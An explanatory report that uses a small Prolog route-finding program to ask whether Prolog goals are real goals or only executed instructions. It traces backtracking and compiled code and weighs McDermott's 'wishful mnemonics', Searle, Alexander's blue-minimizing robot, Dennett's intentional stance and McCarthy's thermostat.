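# Does a Prolog program pursue goals? Goal-directed behaviour and the execution of instructions

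## How Prolog works, and what it calls a goal

Prolog is a programming language based on logic. A Prolog program consists of facts and if-then rules, and a user runs it by entering a statement that the system tries to prove from them. Alain Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel developed the language in Marseille in the summer of 1972, and Roussel's wife Jacqueline suggested the name, short for *programmation en logique*. Robert Kowalski, a logician at Edinburgh who had visited Marseille that spring and worked on the same ideas, describes this history in *The Early Years of Logic Programming* (1988).

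In Prolog, a "goal" is a statement that the system has to prove. Outside programming, a goal is an end that something pursues, and it is not obvious that the two meanings have much in common. A person whose goal is to reach the study will try going through the garden if the kitchen is a dead end. A Prolog system that has to prove there is a path to the study will also try the garden if the kitchen leads nowhere, but it finishes once it has printed a route, whether or not anyone goes to the study. Does a Prolog program pursue goals, or does it only carry out instructions that programmers call goals? People ask a similar question about AI agents, whose workings are far harder to inspect. A six-line Prolog program has no hidden parts, so we can write out every step and ask which of them, if any, amounts to pursuing something.

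In this report, "Prolog goal" means a statement that a Prolog system has to prove, and "goal" alone has its ordinary sense.

### Facts, rules and queries

The following program finds routes through a small house.

```
door(hall,kitchen).
door(kitchen,study).
door(hall,garden).
door(garden,study).

path(X,X,[X]).
path(X,Y,[X|P]) :- door(X,Z), path(Z,Y,P).
```

Each of the six entries is a clause and ends with a full stop. The four `door` clauses are facts, which state that a door leads from the hall to the kitchen, from the kitchen to the study, and so on. They hold in one direction only, since nothing in the program implies a door from the kitchen back to the hall. Words in lower case name particular things or relations. Capital letters are variables, which can stand for anything, and square brackets enclose a list.

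The clause `path(X,X,[X])` is also a fact, but a general one. It means that there is a path from any place to itself, and that this path is the list containing just that place. The last clause is a rule. The sign `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and `[X|P]` is a list whose first item is X and whose remaining items form the list P. The rule therefore means that the list `[X|P]` is a path from X to Y if a door leads from X to some place Z and P is a path from Z to Y. The part before the "if" is the head of the clause, and the part after it is the body. The relation `path` occurs in both, so the rule defines longer paths from shorter ones, which programmers call recursion.

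The system has no understanding of houses. If a programmer replaced the names of the rooms with names of airports and `door` with `flight`, every step of the computation would be the same. The query `path(attic,attic,P)` even produces the answer `[attic]`, although the name `attic` appears nowhere in the program, because the general fact about paths applies to any name.

A query is the Prolog goal that a user types in to start a computation. The one to follow here is

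```
?- path(hall,study,P).
```

which amounts to asking whether there is a path from the hall to the study and, if so, what it is.

The basic operation in answering the query is unification. Two expressions unify if some choice of values for their variables makes them identical. The query does not unify with `path(X,X,[X])`, because X would have to be the hall and the study at once. It does unify with the head of the rule: X becomes `hall`, Y becomes `study`, and P becomes a list that begins with `hall` and whose tail is not yet settled. The rule thus receives the two rooms from the query and returns the beginning of an answer. Kowalski (1974), in *Logic for Problem Solving*, a set of lecture notes from Edinburgh, describes the result as computation by successive approximation. Each step adds something to the output, whether or not the computation eventually succeeds.

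### Tracing the query to its two answers

Backward chaining is reasoning from the statement to be proved back to the facts that would prove it. Prolog does this with a list of pending Prolog goals, which at first contains only the query. At each step, the system takes the leftmost entry and searches the clauses from top to bottom until it finds one whose head unifies with that entry. It then replaces the entry with the clause's body and applies the new variable values to the rest of the list. A fact has no body, so matching one removes the entry without adding any new ones. The proof is complete when the list is empty.

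Here is the list after each step, with the clause that produced it on the right. The variables are numbered because each use of the rule needs fresh copies of them.

```
     Pending Prolog goals                     Clause used, and values found

0    path(hall,study,P)                       (the query)
1    door(hall,Z1), path(Z1,study,P1)         rule for path;        P  = [hall|P1]
2    path(kitchen,study,P1)                   door(hall,kitchen);   Z1 = kitchen
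3    door(kitchen,Z2), path(Z2,study,P2)      rule for path;        P1 = [kitchen|P2]
4    path(study,study,P2)                     door(kitchen,study);  Z2 = study
5    (none)                                   path(X,X,[X]);        P2 = [study]
```

The system combines the values into `P = [hall,kitchen,study]` and prints the result. At line 2, two clauses could match `door(hall,Z1)`, one for the kitchen and one for the garden. The system used the kitchen clause because it comes earlier in the program, and recorded that the garden clause was still untried.

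A user who wants another answer types a semicolon. The system then treats the success as a failure and backtracks. It returns to the last point where an untried clause remained, undoes every value it has assigned since then, and tries the next clause.

```
4    path(study,study,P2)                     (back to this list)
6    door(study,Z3), path(Z3,study,P3)        rule for path;        P2 = [study|P3]
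     no clause matches door(study,Z3): failure

1    door(hall,Z1), path(Z1,study,P1)         (back to this list)
7    path(garden,study,P1)                    door(hall,garden);    Z1 = garden
8    door(garden,Z2), path(Z2,study,P2)       rule for path;        P1 = [garden|P2]
9    path(study,study,P2)                     door(garden,study);   Z2 = study
10   (none)                                   path(X,X,[X]);        P2 = [study]
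```

The most recent untried clause was the rule at line 4, where the general fact had matched. Using the rule there requires a path out of the study and back into it, but no door leads out of the study. The kitchen has no second door out either, so the system goes back to line 1, tries the garden, and finds `P = [hall,garden,study]`. After another semicolon, the system tries the rule from the study again and fails for the same reason. No clauses remain, so it reports `false`, meaning that it has found no more proofs.

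Logicians call each step of this procedure SLD resolution, for "selective linear definite clause resolution". Resolution is a rule of inference that cancels a statement in one clause against its denial in another. "Selective" means that a fixed rule picks which entry in the list to work on, "linear" that each step starts from the list the previous step left, and "definite" that every program clause has exactly one conclusion. Kowalski recalls that Robert Hill, a doctoral student at Edinburgh, first called the system LUSH and proved it complete, and that Krzysztof Apt and Maarten van Emden later used the name SLD.

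Completeness means that if an answer follows from the program, some sequence of steps will prove it. Prolog does not fully have this property, because it follows one sequence as far as it will go before it tries another. If a programmer adds the fact `door(kitchen,hall)` just above `door(kitchen,study)`, both routes to the study still exist and can still be proved, but the system now goes back and forth between the hall and the kitchen forever and never prints anything. Kowalski writes that he found this search strategy hard to accept at first, and that he came to appreciate Prolog's balance between a fairly primitive theorem prover and a very high-level programming language only around 1976.

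### One rule, two readings

The rule for `path` has so far been described in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is as a statement about the house: there is a path from X to Y if a door leads from X to some Z and a path leads from Z to Y. This statement is true or false whether or not any computer exists. The other is as a procedure: to find a path from X to Y, find a door from X to some Z, then find a path from Z to Y. Computer scientists call these the declarative and the procedural reading. *The Fox and the Crow*, a later book chapter by Kowalski, gives the general pattern: "Conclusion if Conditions" becomes "To derive the Conclusion, derive the Conditions."

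In his 1974 notes, Kowalski works out the idea for every kind of clause and describes the procedural side in two vocabularies, one of problems and one of programming. Applied to the house program, his readings are as follows.

| Clause | As a statement | As a problem | As a piece of program |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact, such as `door(hall,kitchen)` | A door leads from the hall to the kitchen. | A problem already solved | A procedure with an empty body |
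| The rule for `path` | There is a path from X to Y if there is a door from X to some Z and a path from Z to Y. | A method for reducing one problem to two others | A procedure whose body contains two calls |
| The query `path(hall,study,P)` | No P is a path from the hall to the study. | Find a P that is a path from the hall to the study. | A call that starts the program |
| The empty clause | A contradiction | A mark of success | The instruction to halt |

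Read as a statement, the query denies that there is a path to the study. In Kowalski's notation a query is a clause with a body and no head, which he calls a "goal statement", and a clause of that form is a denial. SLD resolution is a method of proof by contradiction. It combines the denial with the program and derives a contradiction, and the values that produced the contradiction are the path. The query as a statement is therefore an assumption to be refuted, not a wish to get to the study. It becomes an imperative only in the problem column, where Kowalski words it as a command beginning with "Find". Both descriptions fit the same run of the same program, so the grammatical mood in which people describe a query is weak evidence about what the system is doing.

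The declarative reading was much of the attraction for the people who proposed logic as a programming language. Van Emden (1974), in *First order predicate logic as a high-level program language*, argued that logic would be a useful next step in the development of higher-level languages, in which programs look more like specifications and less like sequences of commands. One practical benefit is that the program does not fix which items are input and which are output. The query `path(hall,Y,P)` lists everything reachable from the hall, in five answers, beginning with the hall. The query `path(X,study,P)` lists the places from which one can reach the study, and `path(hall,study,[hall,garden,study])` checks a route that the user already has. Kowalski makes the point with a three-argument procedure for joining lists, which has eight such uses, one for each choice of which arguments the user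 supplies.

The declarative reading leaves out how the work gets done. Kowalski's 1974 conference paper illustrates this with a sorting example, which the summary *Predicate Logic as Programming Language* (2014) retells. A sorted version of a list is a permutation of it that is in order. A computer could generate permutations and test each for order, generate ordered lists and test whether each is a permutation, or build up longer and longer ordered parts. These methods have the same meaning, since each computes the same relation between a list and its sorted version, but their efficiency differs enormously.

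Kowalski expressed the distinction as an equation in the title of his 1979 paper, "Algorithm = Logic + Control". Logic is what the clauses state, and control is how the system uses them. Kowalski later explained that control is fixed for the Prolog programmer. The system takes the leftmost goal first, tries clauses from top to bottom, and backtracks on failure, so the programmer has to rewrite the logic to get different behaviour. His Edinburgh colleague Pat Hayes, who had been arguing that computation is controlled deduction, preferred to leave the logic alone and vary the control.

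The house program shows that knowing what a program states is not enough to predict what it will do. Swapping the two halves of the rule's body, so that it reads `path(Z,Y,P), door(X,Z)`, does not change what the rule states, because "A and B" is true exactly when "B and A" is true. The system still prints the kitchen route and then the garden route. But when asked for a third, it runs forever instead of reporting `false`. It constructs longer and longer routes into the study and checks each of them for a door from the hall.

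A remark in Kowalski's 1974 notes suggests that working backwards from the query might make a difference to whether a system has goals. He sorts proof procedures into top-down ones, which begin from the conclusion, and bottom-up ones, which begin from the facts. In a list of comparisons, he pairs teleology, or explanation by ends, with the top-down kind and determinism with the bottom-up kind. On the house program, a bottom-up procedure would go through the doors and derive all ten paths between the four rooms, counting the four that consist of a single room, whatever the user had asked. Backward chaining uses only clauses that match something pending. Kowalski calls such procedures "goal-directed", and the description is clearly right in the sense that what the system does depends on what it has to prove.

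The comparison with determinism works less well for Prolog, because Kowalski was writing about logic programs in general, which leave the order of work open. Prolog fixes that order, so the same program and query lead to the same steps every time, and the top-down procedure is deterministic. In this literature, "goal-directed" describes where a proof begins. In the sense that matters for people and agents, goal-directed behaviour is chosen because of the outcome it leads to, and changes when another route to that outcome is needed. Using the same term for both does not show that backward chaining is goal-directed in this second sense, which would need a separate argument.

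### Where the word came from

Artificial intelligence researchers used the word "goal" before logic programming existed. In 1959, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon reported on a program called the General Problem Solver. According to a university lecture page on *The General Problem Solver*, the basic idea was a mechanism for setting up and resolving goals and subgoals, so that one could give the system a problem with a goal and leave the rest to it. A subgoal is a smaller problem whose solution helps with a larger one. Researchers came to call this approach problem reduction, and Kowalski says it motivated his term "goal statement".

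Planning languages were the other source of the word "goal". Hewitt (1969), in *PLANNER*, presented a language for proving theorems and manipulating models in a robot, in which a program could establish goals and dismiss them once they were satisfied. Gerald Sussman, Terry Winograd and Eugene Charniak then implemented part of it as Micro-Planner, and Sussman and Winograd (1970), in *Micro-Planner Reference Manual*, made it available to other users. A Stanford edition of the manual, Sussman and Winograd (1978), presents Planner as perhaps the first of a new level of languages, oriented towards accomplishing "tasks (or goals)" that break down into subtasks. Its central function, THGOAL, calls the interpreter to try to prove an assertion. By this point the word covered both a task to accomplish and a statement to prove, and there is no sign that anyone saw a difficulty in using it for both.

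The manual's worked example would be familiar to any Prolog programmer. The database lists Turing and Socrates as human and Socrates as Greek, and a theorem lets the system infer that anything human is fallible. The task is to find a fallible Greek. The system may try Turing first, establish that he is fallible, and then fail to show that he is Greek. It then goes back to where it chose Turing, chooses Socrates instead, and succeeds.

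Kowalski used the same example in 1974 for the opposite purpose. He wrote that others had used it to explain how Planner programs behave, whereas he wanted to show that one could understand a logic program without knowing anything about the behaviour it causes in a machine. Later in the notes he did discuss that behaviour, pointing out that a system which looks for a Greek before it looks for something fallible never tries Turing, because the database contains only one Greek.

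The languages differed, though, in a way that bears on the word "goal", because Micro-Planner programs could change their database while satisfying one. In one of the manual's examples, the goal is to put one block on another. The theorem for it looks up what the block is standing on, erases that fact, and asserts that the block now stands somewhere else. Sussman and Winograd recommend thinking of the database as the state of the world and of the prover as manipulating that state. A goal of this sort is rather more like an everyday goal, because satisfying it changes the modelled world. The query to the house program, by contrast, leaves the program's six clauses unchanged and produces only a list of rooms.

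Planner could use a single implication, "A if B", in several ways. Kowalski lists four, including "given B, assert A" and "to show A, show B", which corresponds to backward chaining in Prolog. Early critics saw Prolog as a reinvention of Planner. Kowalski thinks they missed the new idea, that clauses of this simple form were enough for a general-purpose programming language. The word "goal" came to Prolog from systems whose designers were thinking about problem solving and robots, and it lost most of those associations in Prolog.

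### Agents, learning agents and utility functions

Three further terms come from the study of systems that act. An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. *The Fox and the Crow*, in which Kowalski models an agent's goals and beliefs as sentences of logic, says that besides thinking, an intelligent agent needs to observe changes in the world and perform actions that change the world in return. A robot that senses which doors are open and drives through them is an agent by this definition. So is a program that reads incoming mail and sends replies, since the surroundings need not be physical.

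A learning agent is one whose behaviour is shaped by training on data or reward and not written out by a programmer. Reward is a number that the agent receives during training as a measure of how well it is doing. One could train a robot to find the study by letting it move at random at first, rewarding it whenever it arrived there, and strengthening whatever movements had come before the reward. The robot might then go reliably from the hall to the study without containing any line that corresponds to `path(hall,study,P)`. The web page *Artificial Intelligence with Prolog* describes the trade-off between writing rules explicitly and learning them from data. When the rules are explicit, a person can check whether they are complete and whether they express the intended meaning. A system that learns its rules from data can handle tasks for which nobody knows how to write the rules, such as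 recognising a painting of a flower in a photograph, but nobody can then reason about those rules directly. The same page notes that explicit rules like Prolog's can also be learned, from positive and negative examples, using a technique called inductive logic programming.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If someone wants to reach the study through as few doors as possible, the function might score each route as minus the number of doors. The kitchen and garden routes would then tie at −2. If rain made the garden worth avoiding, an extra penalty for that route would put the kitchen route ahead. Economists and AI researchers use utility functions to describe what an agent would choose among options it may never have met before, which a list of instructions for particular cases cannot do.

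The house program contains no utility function, though it is easy to misread its output as if it did. It prints the kitchen route first only because `door(hall,kitchen)` is above `door(hall,garden)` in the file. Swapping those two lines would make it print the garden route first. Even if the kitchen route ran through twenty rooms, Prolog would follow it to the end and print it before the shorter garden route, as long as the kitchen door was listed first.

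## The view that Prolog only executes instructions

The simplest answer is that Prolog goals are goals in name only. On this view, the system carries out instructions, as a pocket calculator does, and "goal" is a label that programmers inherited from earlier research on problem solving.

### Names in programs

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott published "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", a paper that ridiculed some bad habits of his field, including giving parts of a program names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". In a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), he wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and may mislead many people, himself above all. The researcher should instead call the loop "G0034" and see whether he can convince anyone that it implements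 some part of understanding. McDermott's term for names like "UNDERSTAND" was "wishful mnemonics". Ireson-Paine, in a review also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, explains that they describe what a programmer would like a program to do, not what it does.

McDermott already had a low opinion of Planner, one of the languages from which Prolog took its vocabulary. In *Why Conniving is Better than Planning*, Sussman and McDermott (1972) argued that Planner's automatic backtracking encouraged inefficient algorithms and hid from users what was going on. They also complained of basic operations with "powerful names whose power is only superficial". THGOAL, Micro-Planner's operation for requesting a proof, would be an obvious example.

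We can try McDermott's renaming test on the house program. Prolog reserves initial capitals for variables, so the new names must start with a lowercase g.

```
g0033(a,b).
g0033(b,c).
g0033(a,d).
g0033(d,c).

g0034(X,X,[X]).
g0034(X,Y,[X|P]) :- g0033(X,Z), g0034(Z,Y,P).
```

The query is now `g0034(a,c,P)`. The system matches the same clauses in the same order, backtracks at the same points, and prints `[a,b,c]` and then `[a,d,c]`. Someone who saw only this version would have no reason to think of houses or anyone trying to get anywhere. The program never contained the word "goal", so that word didn't need renaming. It occurs in manuals and textbooks, and in the heading of the traces above, where "pending items" would have worked as well.

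Renaming removes one reason for thinking that a program has goals. It cannot show that the program has none, since a program with goals would also run the same way under other names. Anyone who still wants to use the word "goal" has to point to something in the procedure that justifies it.

Such names can spread without anyone being dishonest. Phil Agre, writing in 1997 about his attempts to reform AI research, held that the field's practical purpose was to build systems whose operation people can narrate "using intentional vocabulary", such as planning and choosing. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces passages in which he denies that this is conscious deception. He thought AI researchers mostly found it irrelevant whether a system really plans or chooses, and wanted a formal definition they could build something from. Prolog's definition of a goal, for example, is exact enough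 to program but leaves open whether the system pursues anything.

### From a Prolog goal to a call instruction

The second argument is based on what the machine does. The first Prolog system, at Marseille, was an interpreter written in Fortran that read the clauses and worked through them. David Warren and his colleagues at Edinburgh later wrote a compiler, which translates the clauses into simpler instructions before the program runs. In *An Abstract Prolog Instruction Set* (1983), Warren generalised the approach by describing the instructions of an imaginary computer designed for Prolog. Aït-Kaci's tutorial on the design, *Warren's Abstract Machine* (1991), calls it the de facto standard for Prolog compilers.

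To keep the code short, suppose that we only want to know whether there is a path and not what it is. The rule for `path` then needs two arguments instead of three:

```
path(X,Y) :- door(X,Z), path(Z,Y).
```

Aït-Kaci compiles a rule of the same shape, and the result is shown below with our names in place of his. A1 and A2 are registers, small storage places through which one procedure passes arguments to another. X3, Y1 and Y2 are also storage places, not the variables X and Y of the rule.

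```
path/2:  allocate 2            reserve space for two saved values
         get_variable X3, A1   copy the first argument (X)
         get_variable Y1, A2   save the second argument (Y)
         put_value X3, A1      load X as first argument
         put_variable Y2, A2   load a new variable (Z) as second argument
         call door/2           jump to the code for door
         put_value Y2, A1      load Z as first argument
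         put_value Y1, A2      load Y as second argument
         call path/2           jump to the code for path
         deallocate            release the space and return
```

The rule's body contains two Prolog goals, `door(X,Z)` and `path(Z,Y)`. Each compiles to two instructions that load arguments, followed by a `call` instruction. `call` stores the address of the next instruction, so that the machine can return there, and jumps to the start of the code for `door` or `path`. A query compiles like a rule without a head. For `path(hall,study)`, the machine loads `hall` into A1 and `study` into A2, then calls `path/2`.

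Backtracking is also compiled into storing and jumping. When a procedure has several clauses, the code for the first one begins by saving a choice point, a record of the current state and the address of the next clause. Clauses in the middle update the address, and the last clause discards the record. After a failure, the machine restores the state from the latest choice point and jumps to the address in it. No instruction compares routes or measures the distance to the study.

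Aït-Kaci calls the statements in a clause's body "goals", but he also describes them as procedure calls that pass arguments by unification. When a payroll program calls a procedure to work out someone's tax, nobody concludes that the program has the goal of working out the tax. If a Prolog goal is just a procedure call with an unusual way of passing arguments, it is hard to see why executing one should mean that the program has a goal.

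### The query that never ends

The endless loop mentioned in the first section gives this view further support. It begins when a programmer adds `door(kitchen,hall)` above `door(kitchen,study)`:

```
door(hall,kitchen).
door(kitchen,hall).
door(kitchen,study).
door(hall,garden).
door(garden,study).
```

The two clauses for `path` stay as they were, and the query `path(hall,study,P)` now leads to these steps:

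```
     Pending Prolog goals                     Clause used, and values found

0    path(hall,study,P)                       (the query)
1    door(hall,Z1), path(Z1,study,P1)         rule for path;        P  = [hall|P1]
2    path(kitchen,study,P1)                   door(hall,kitchen);   Z1 = kitchen
3    door(kitchen,Z2), path(Z2,study,P2)      rule for path;        P1 = [kitchen|P2]
4    path(hall,study,P2)                      door(kitchen,hall);   Z2 = hall
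5    door(hall,Z3), path(Z3,study,P3)         rule for path;        P2 = [hall|P3]
6    path(kitchen,study,P3)                   door(hall,kitchen);   Z3 = kitchen
     ...
```

Line 4 is the query again, with P2 in place of P. Since Prolog always tries the clauses in the same order, the same four steps keep repeating, and the partial answer grows as `[hall,kitchen,hall,kitchen,...]`. Each round also leaves two choice points, one for the garden and one for the door from the kitchen to the study. Prolog would return to them only if it ran out of matching clauses, and here there is always another match. In practice, the query ends when memory is full or the user interrupts it.

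If the programmer puts the new fact one line lower, after `door(kitchen,study)`, the system prints the kitchen route at once. A user who keeps asking for more answers then gets `[hall,kitchen,hall,kitchen,study]` and routes that go through the hall three times, four times and so on, but never the garden route.

Goal-directed behaviour changes when another route to the outcome is needed. A person who wanted to reach the study and found herself back in the hall would not keep walking to the kitchen and back indefinitely, but the house program does, even though two other routes are available. This is not conclusive, because doing badly at something is compatible with having it as a goal. Someone lost in fog may walk in circles while wanting very much to get home. But a lost walker who recognises the same gate for the third time usually changes what she is doing, and the house program keeps no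 record that would allow it to detect the repetition.

The system's behaviour after a success also fits the view that it only follows a procedure. If someone locks the door to the study a minute after the system has printed a route, the system does not search for another one. If the program lists a door that does not exist, the system does not detect the mistake. When there is no route, the system prints `false` and stops, just as it stops after finding one.

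People also stop once they have achieved something, so stopping by itself proves little. But the system stops when it has a proof, wherever the user is, which rules out the idea that the house program has the goal of getting anyone to the study. It could still have the more modest goal of finding a proof.

### Borrowed meaning

Even the description of the program as looking for a route to the study may reflect its users' interpretation more than anything in the program. The philosopher John Searle distinguished intrinsic from derived intentionality, where "intentionality" means being about something. A thirsty person's desire is intrinsically about water, whatever anyone else thinks, while the word "water" on a bottle derives its meaning from how readers of English understand it.

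In 1980 Searle used this idea to argue against the claim that a computer could understand language just by running the right program. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese and receive sensible answers, but the person in the room understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle thought a computer running a program is in the same position.

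The house program is an easy case for him. As the first section noted, its clauses could equally be about flights between airports. A doctor might also read `door(hall,kitchen)` as a record that one patient infected another, and use `path` to trace an outbreak. Whoever types the query decides what it is about, and nothing in the run favours one description over the other. So if the system had the goal of finding a way to the study, it would be equally true that it had the goal of tracing an infection.

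A common reply to Searle is that meaning could come from connecting a program to the world. If a robot with a camera and wheels used the symbol `study` only when it saw or approached the study, the symbol's meaning would no longer depend on how a user read it. Searle rejected this reply, arguing that the person in the room could be handling symbols from a camera and sending symbols to motors without knowing it, and would still understand nothing. Philosophers still disagree about this. Even if the reply is right, it does not apply to the house program, which has no camera or wheels.

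### The blue-minimizing robot

A robot with a camera may also get its goals from the people around it, as Scott Alexander argues in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011). His robot has a camera and a laser on a turret. It repeatedly moves forward a certain distance, sweeps its camera around, and works out the average colour values in the image. If the blue value is above a threshold, the robot stops, fires its laser at the corresponding part of the world, and moves on. An observer would say that it destroys blue objects. It might be a surgical robot that removes cancer cells stained with a blue dye, or one that the Department of Homeland Security built to fight terrorists in blue uniforms. Either way, it would be tempting to call it a machine for minimizing the amount of blue in the world.

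Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object five metres in front of it. The robot fires at the hologram, which has no effect, and does the same every time it enters the room. Destroying the projector would reduce the amount of blue, but the robot does not fire at it because it is not blue. Next, he imagines someone fitting the robot's camera with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot does nothing to prevent this, and afterwards it shoots yellow objects.

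Adding intelligence to the robot would not change what it does. Alexander imagines a side module with human-level intelligence but no access to the robot's code, so it can learn about itself only by watching the robot's behaviour. The module might well conclude that it is on a quest to rid the world of blue. Even if someone taught it exactly how hologram projectors work, the robot would keep firing at the hologram, because the code that controls the laser would be the same. After the lens was fitted, the module would know that it was shooting yellow things, and might be horrified and wonder what had happened to its resolve.

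Alexander then jokingly sends the robot to three advisers. Quirinus Quirrell, a fictional professor, says that robots only pretend to care about blue and really want status. The economist Robin Hanson suggests that one agent inside the robot wants to minimize blue and another wants to minimize yellow, and that they might take turns. Anna Salamon tells it that robots are not automatically strategic and have to learn techniques for staying focused on their goals. Alexander thinks each explanation has some merit, but that the basic mistake was calling the machine a blue-minimizing robot.

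He does not think a more careful description of its goal would solve the problem. Saying that the robot minimizes whatever its current visual system represents as blue, except in the case of holograms, would just be adding exceptions until the description fitted the behaviour. The robot finds things that look blue and shoots them. Any goal of destroying blue things belonged to the Department of Homeland Security, and it was lost when programmers turned it into code. Alexander concludes, "The robot is a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer."

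The extra door affects the house program much as the hologram affects the robot. Each procedure served its designer's purpose under the conditions the designer had in mind. When those conditions change, the procedure keeps running but no longer serves that purpose.

### Chess engines, brains and levels of explanation

The fact that a program only executes instructions does not show that it has no goals. Chess engines also execute instructions. A typical engine searches through its possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own replies to those, scores each resulting position, and plays the move with the best result against the best defence. If the opponent blocks one attack, the engine may find another. A person's brain also follows physical law at every moment, and no neuron has the person's goals. If being fully explainable in small mechanical steps ruled out having goals, people would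 not have any either.

A processor's circuits change state according to physical law, as neurons do. The processor does not read its instructions and decide to obey them. One might still try to separate computers from brains because programmers write a computer's instructions, while nobody wrote the laws of physics. That difference may matter to whose goal a machine serves, which is what concerns Searle and Alexander, but it has no bearing on whether small mechanical steps can add up to the pursuit of a goal.

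In the book chapter *Part VI. Common Sense*, Marvin Minsky makes a similar argument about the limitations of machines in general. He thinks most of computers' deficiencies come from the limited ways in which people have programmed them. He dismisses as excuses the ideas that computers are limited because they use only zeros and ones, or because they lack some magical attribute of the brain.

The neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 book on vision offers a more exact way to put this. Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical machinery.

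| Level | House program | Chess engine | Person walking to the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | Finds routes from one room to another | Finds strong moves | Finds a way to the study |
| Algorithmic | Backward chaining and backtracking, with clauses in a fixed order | Search through moves and replies, with a number for each position | Memory of the house and some way of choosing a route, which psychologists understand only in part |
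| Implementational | Compiled instructions running on a processor | Compiled instructions running on a processor | Neurons and muscles |

Explanations at different levels are compatible. Warren left the encoding of his instructions open, so one could run them with an emulator written in C or compile them for a particular computer. The house program would find the same routes either way. It would be odd to say that the compiled program does not really find routes because it only loads registers and jumps. The compilation argument about goals fails for the same reason. It also leaves out a difference between Prolog and the payroll program. Both use call instructions, but Prolog's choice points make those calls part of a search through alternatives, which is visible only at the algorithmic level.

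Marr's levels do not show that the house program has goals, however. A pocket calculator also has a computational level, since it adds numbers, but few people would say it has the goal of adding them. The levels show only that executing instructions does not rule out having goals. This does not affect McDermott's argument, because he never relied on the idea that instructions rule out goals. He asked researchers to establish what their programs do without relying on the names. A chess engine would still defend its king if every procedure were renamed, and one could argue from that behaviour that it has goals. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said of the company's Go program that "AlphaGo's goal is to beat the best human players", a remark Mitchell counts as a wishful mnemonic. But she says that AlphaGo has no goals "in the way humans do", which leaves room for goals of some other kind.

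Searle's argument also survives the reply from physical law, because he accepted that the brain is a machine and claimed that its biology produces meaning in a way that running a program cannot. But his distinction applies to every program, however it behaves, so it puts the house program, a chess engine and any AI agent in the same class. It therefore does not help determine whether a Prolog program differs from an AI agent in having goals.

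Only part of Alexander's argument holds up. The fact that the robot executes code is no reason to deny that it has goals. The hologram and the lens are better evidence that it has none, because they show that its behaviour does not depend on whether it reduces the amount of blue in the world. In the discussion of *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Wei Dai responded with a second robot that behaves the same way for a different reason. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and has a utility function that penalises blue cells. This robot chooses its shots based on the outcome it predicts, but it would presumably fire at the hologram too, because its grid cannot represent a projector. The behaviour alone therefore does not show whether a robot that fires at the hologram lacks a goal or has a poor model of the world.

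The endless loop is open to a similar doubt, since it comes from one part of the program's design. A programmer can fix it by passing along a list of the rooms already visited and requiring that the next room not be on it. A system that checked all the routes through one door, then all those through two, would find the kitchen route without any change to the clauses. Even the original program can adapt to some changes. If someone deletes `door(kitchen,study)` from the first version, the same query produces the garden route, whereas Alexander's robot has no second way of dealing with anything blue. The corrected program would cope with more changes than the original, although both only execute instructions.

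## The view that a system has the goals that help us predict it

Someone who has never heard of backward chaining can still predict what the house program will do with the query `path(hall,study,P)`. If she assumes that it is looking for a way to the study, she will expect it to print a route that ends there. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held, roughly, that a system has a goal if treating it as having that goal is a good way to predict its behaviour. On this view, it doesn't matter how the system produces the behaviour, so a Prolog program can have goals even though it executes instructions.

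### Stones, thermostats and go programs

Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He contrasted it with two other ways of making predictions. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to what the thing is made of. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its maker intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it.

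*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples based on an article by Dennett. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola and not another path, and Newton's laws give us the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple and lead to the same predictions. The third example is the part of the go program AlphaGo that picks a move from the current position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short and lets us predict a good deal about its moves.

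John McCarthy came to a similar view by thinking about programs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) says that ascribing a belief or a want to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. Legitimacy is easiest to check when we know how the machine works, but the ascription is most useful when we don't.

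McCarthy's main example of a legitimate ascription is a thermostat that turns the heat off one degree above the set temperature, turns it on one degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs or goals to it. In his account, it has no opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on.

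John Searle found this very funny. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had and getting the list of three in reply. But McCarthy was claiming less than Searle's story suggests. He admitted that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat and that he used the example partly to provoke people. He also wrote, and Searle could have agreed, that the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

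McCarthy thought that ascribing beliefs and goals had some practical value even in simple cases. When it was too hot upstairs in his house, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither was the case. A stuck valve had kept a controller from shutting off the hot water. Thinking about what each part believed and was trying to do had given him a list of things to check.

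McCarthy also considered a program for which we have a complete listing, as we do for the house program. We could work out everything it does by tracing it, without mentioning beliefs or goals. He favoured mentioning them anyway, partly because they can be easier to understand than the listing, they help with debugging, and they allow general conclusions that no finite number of traces would establish. Suppose the house program fails to print a route that we know exists. If we say that it doesn't know about the door from the garden to the study, we know at once which fact to look for.

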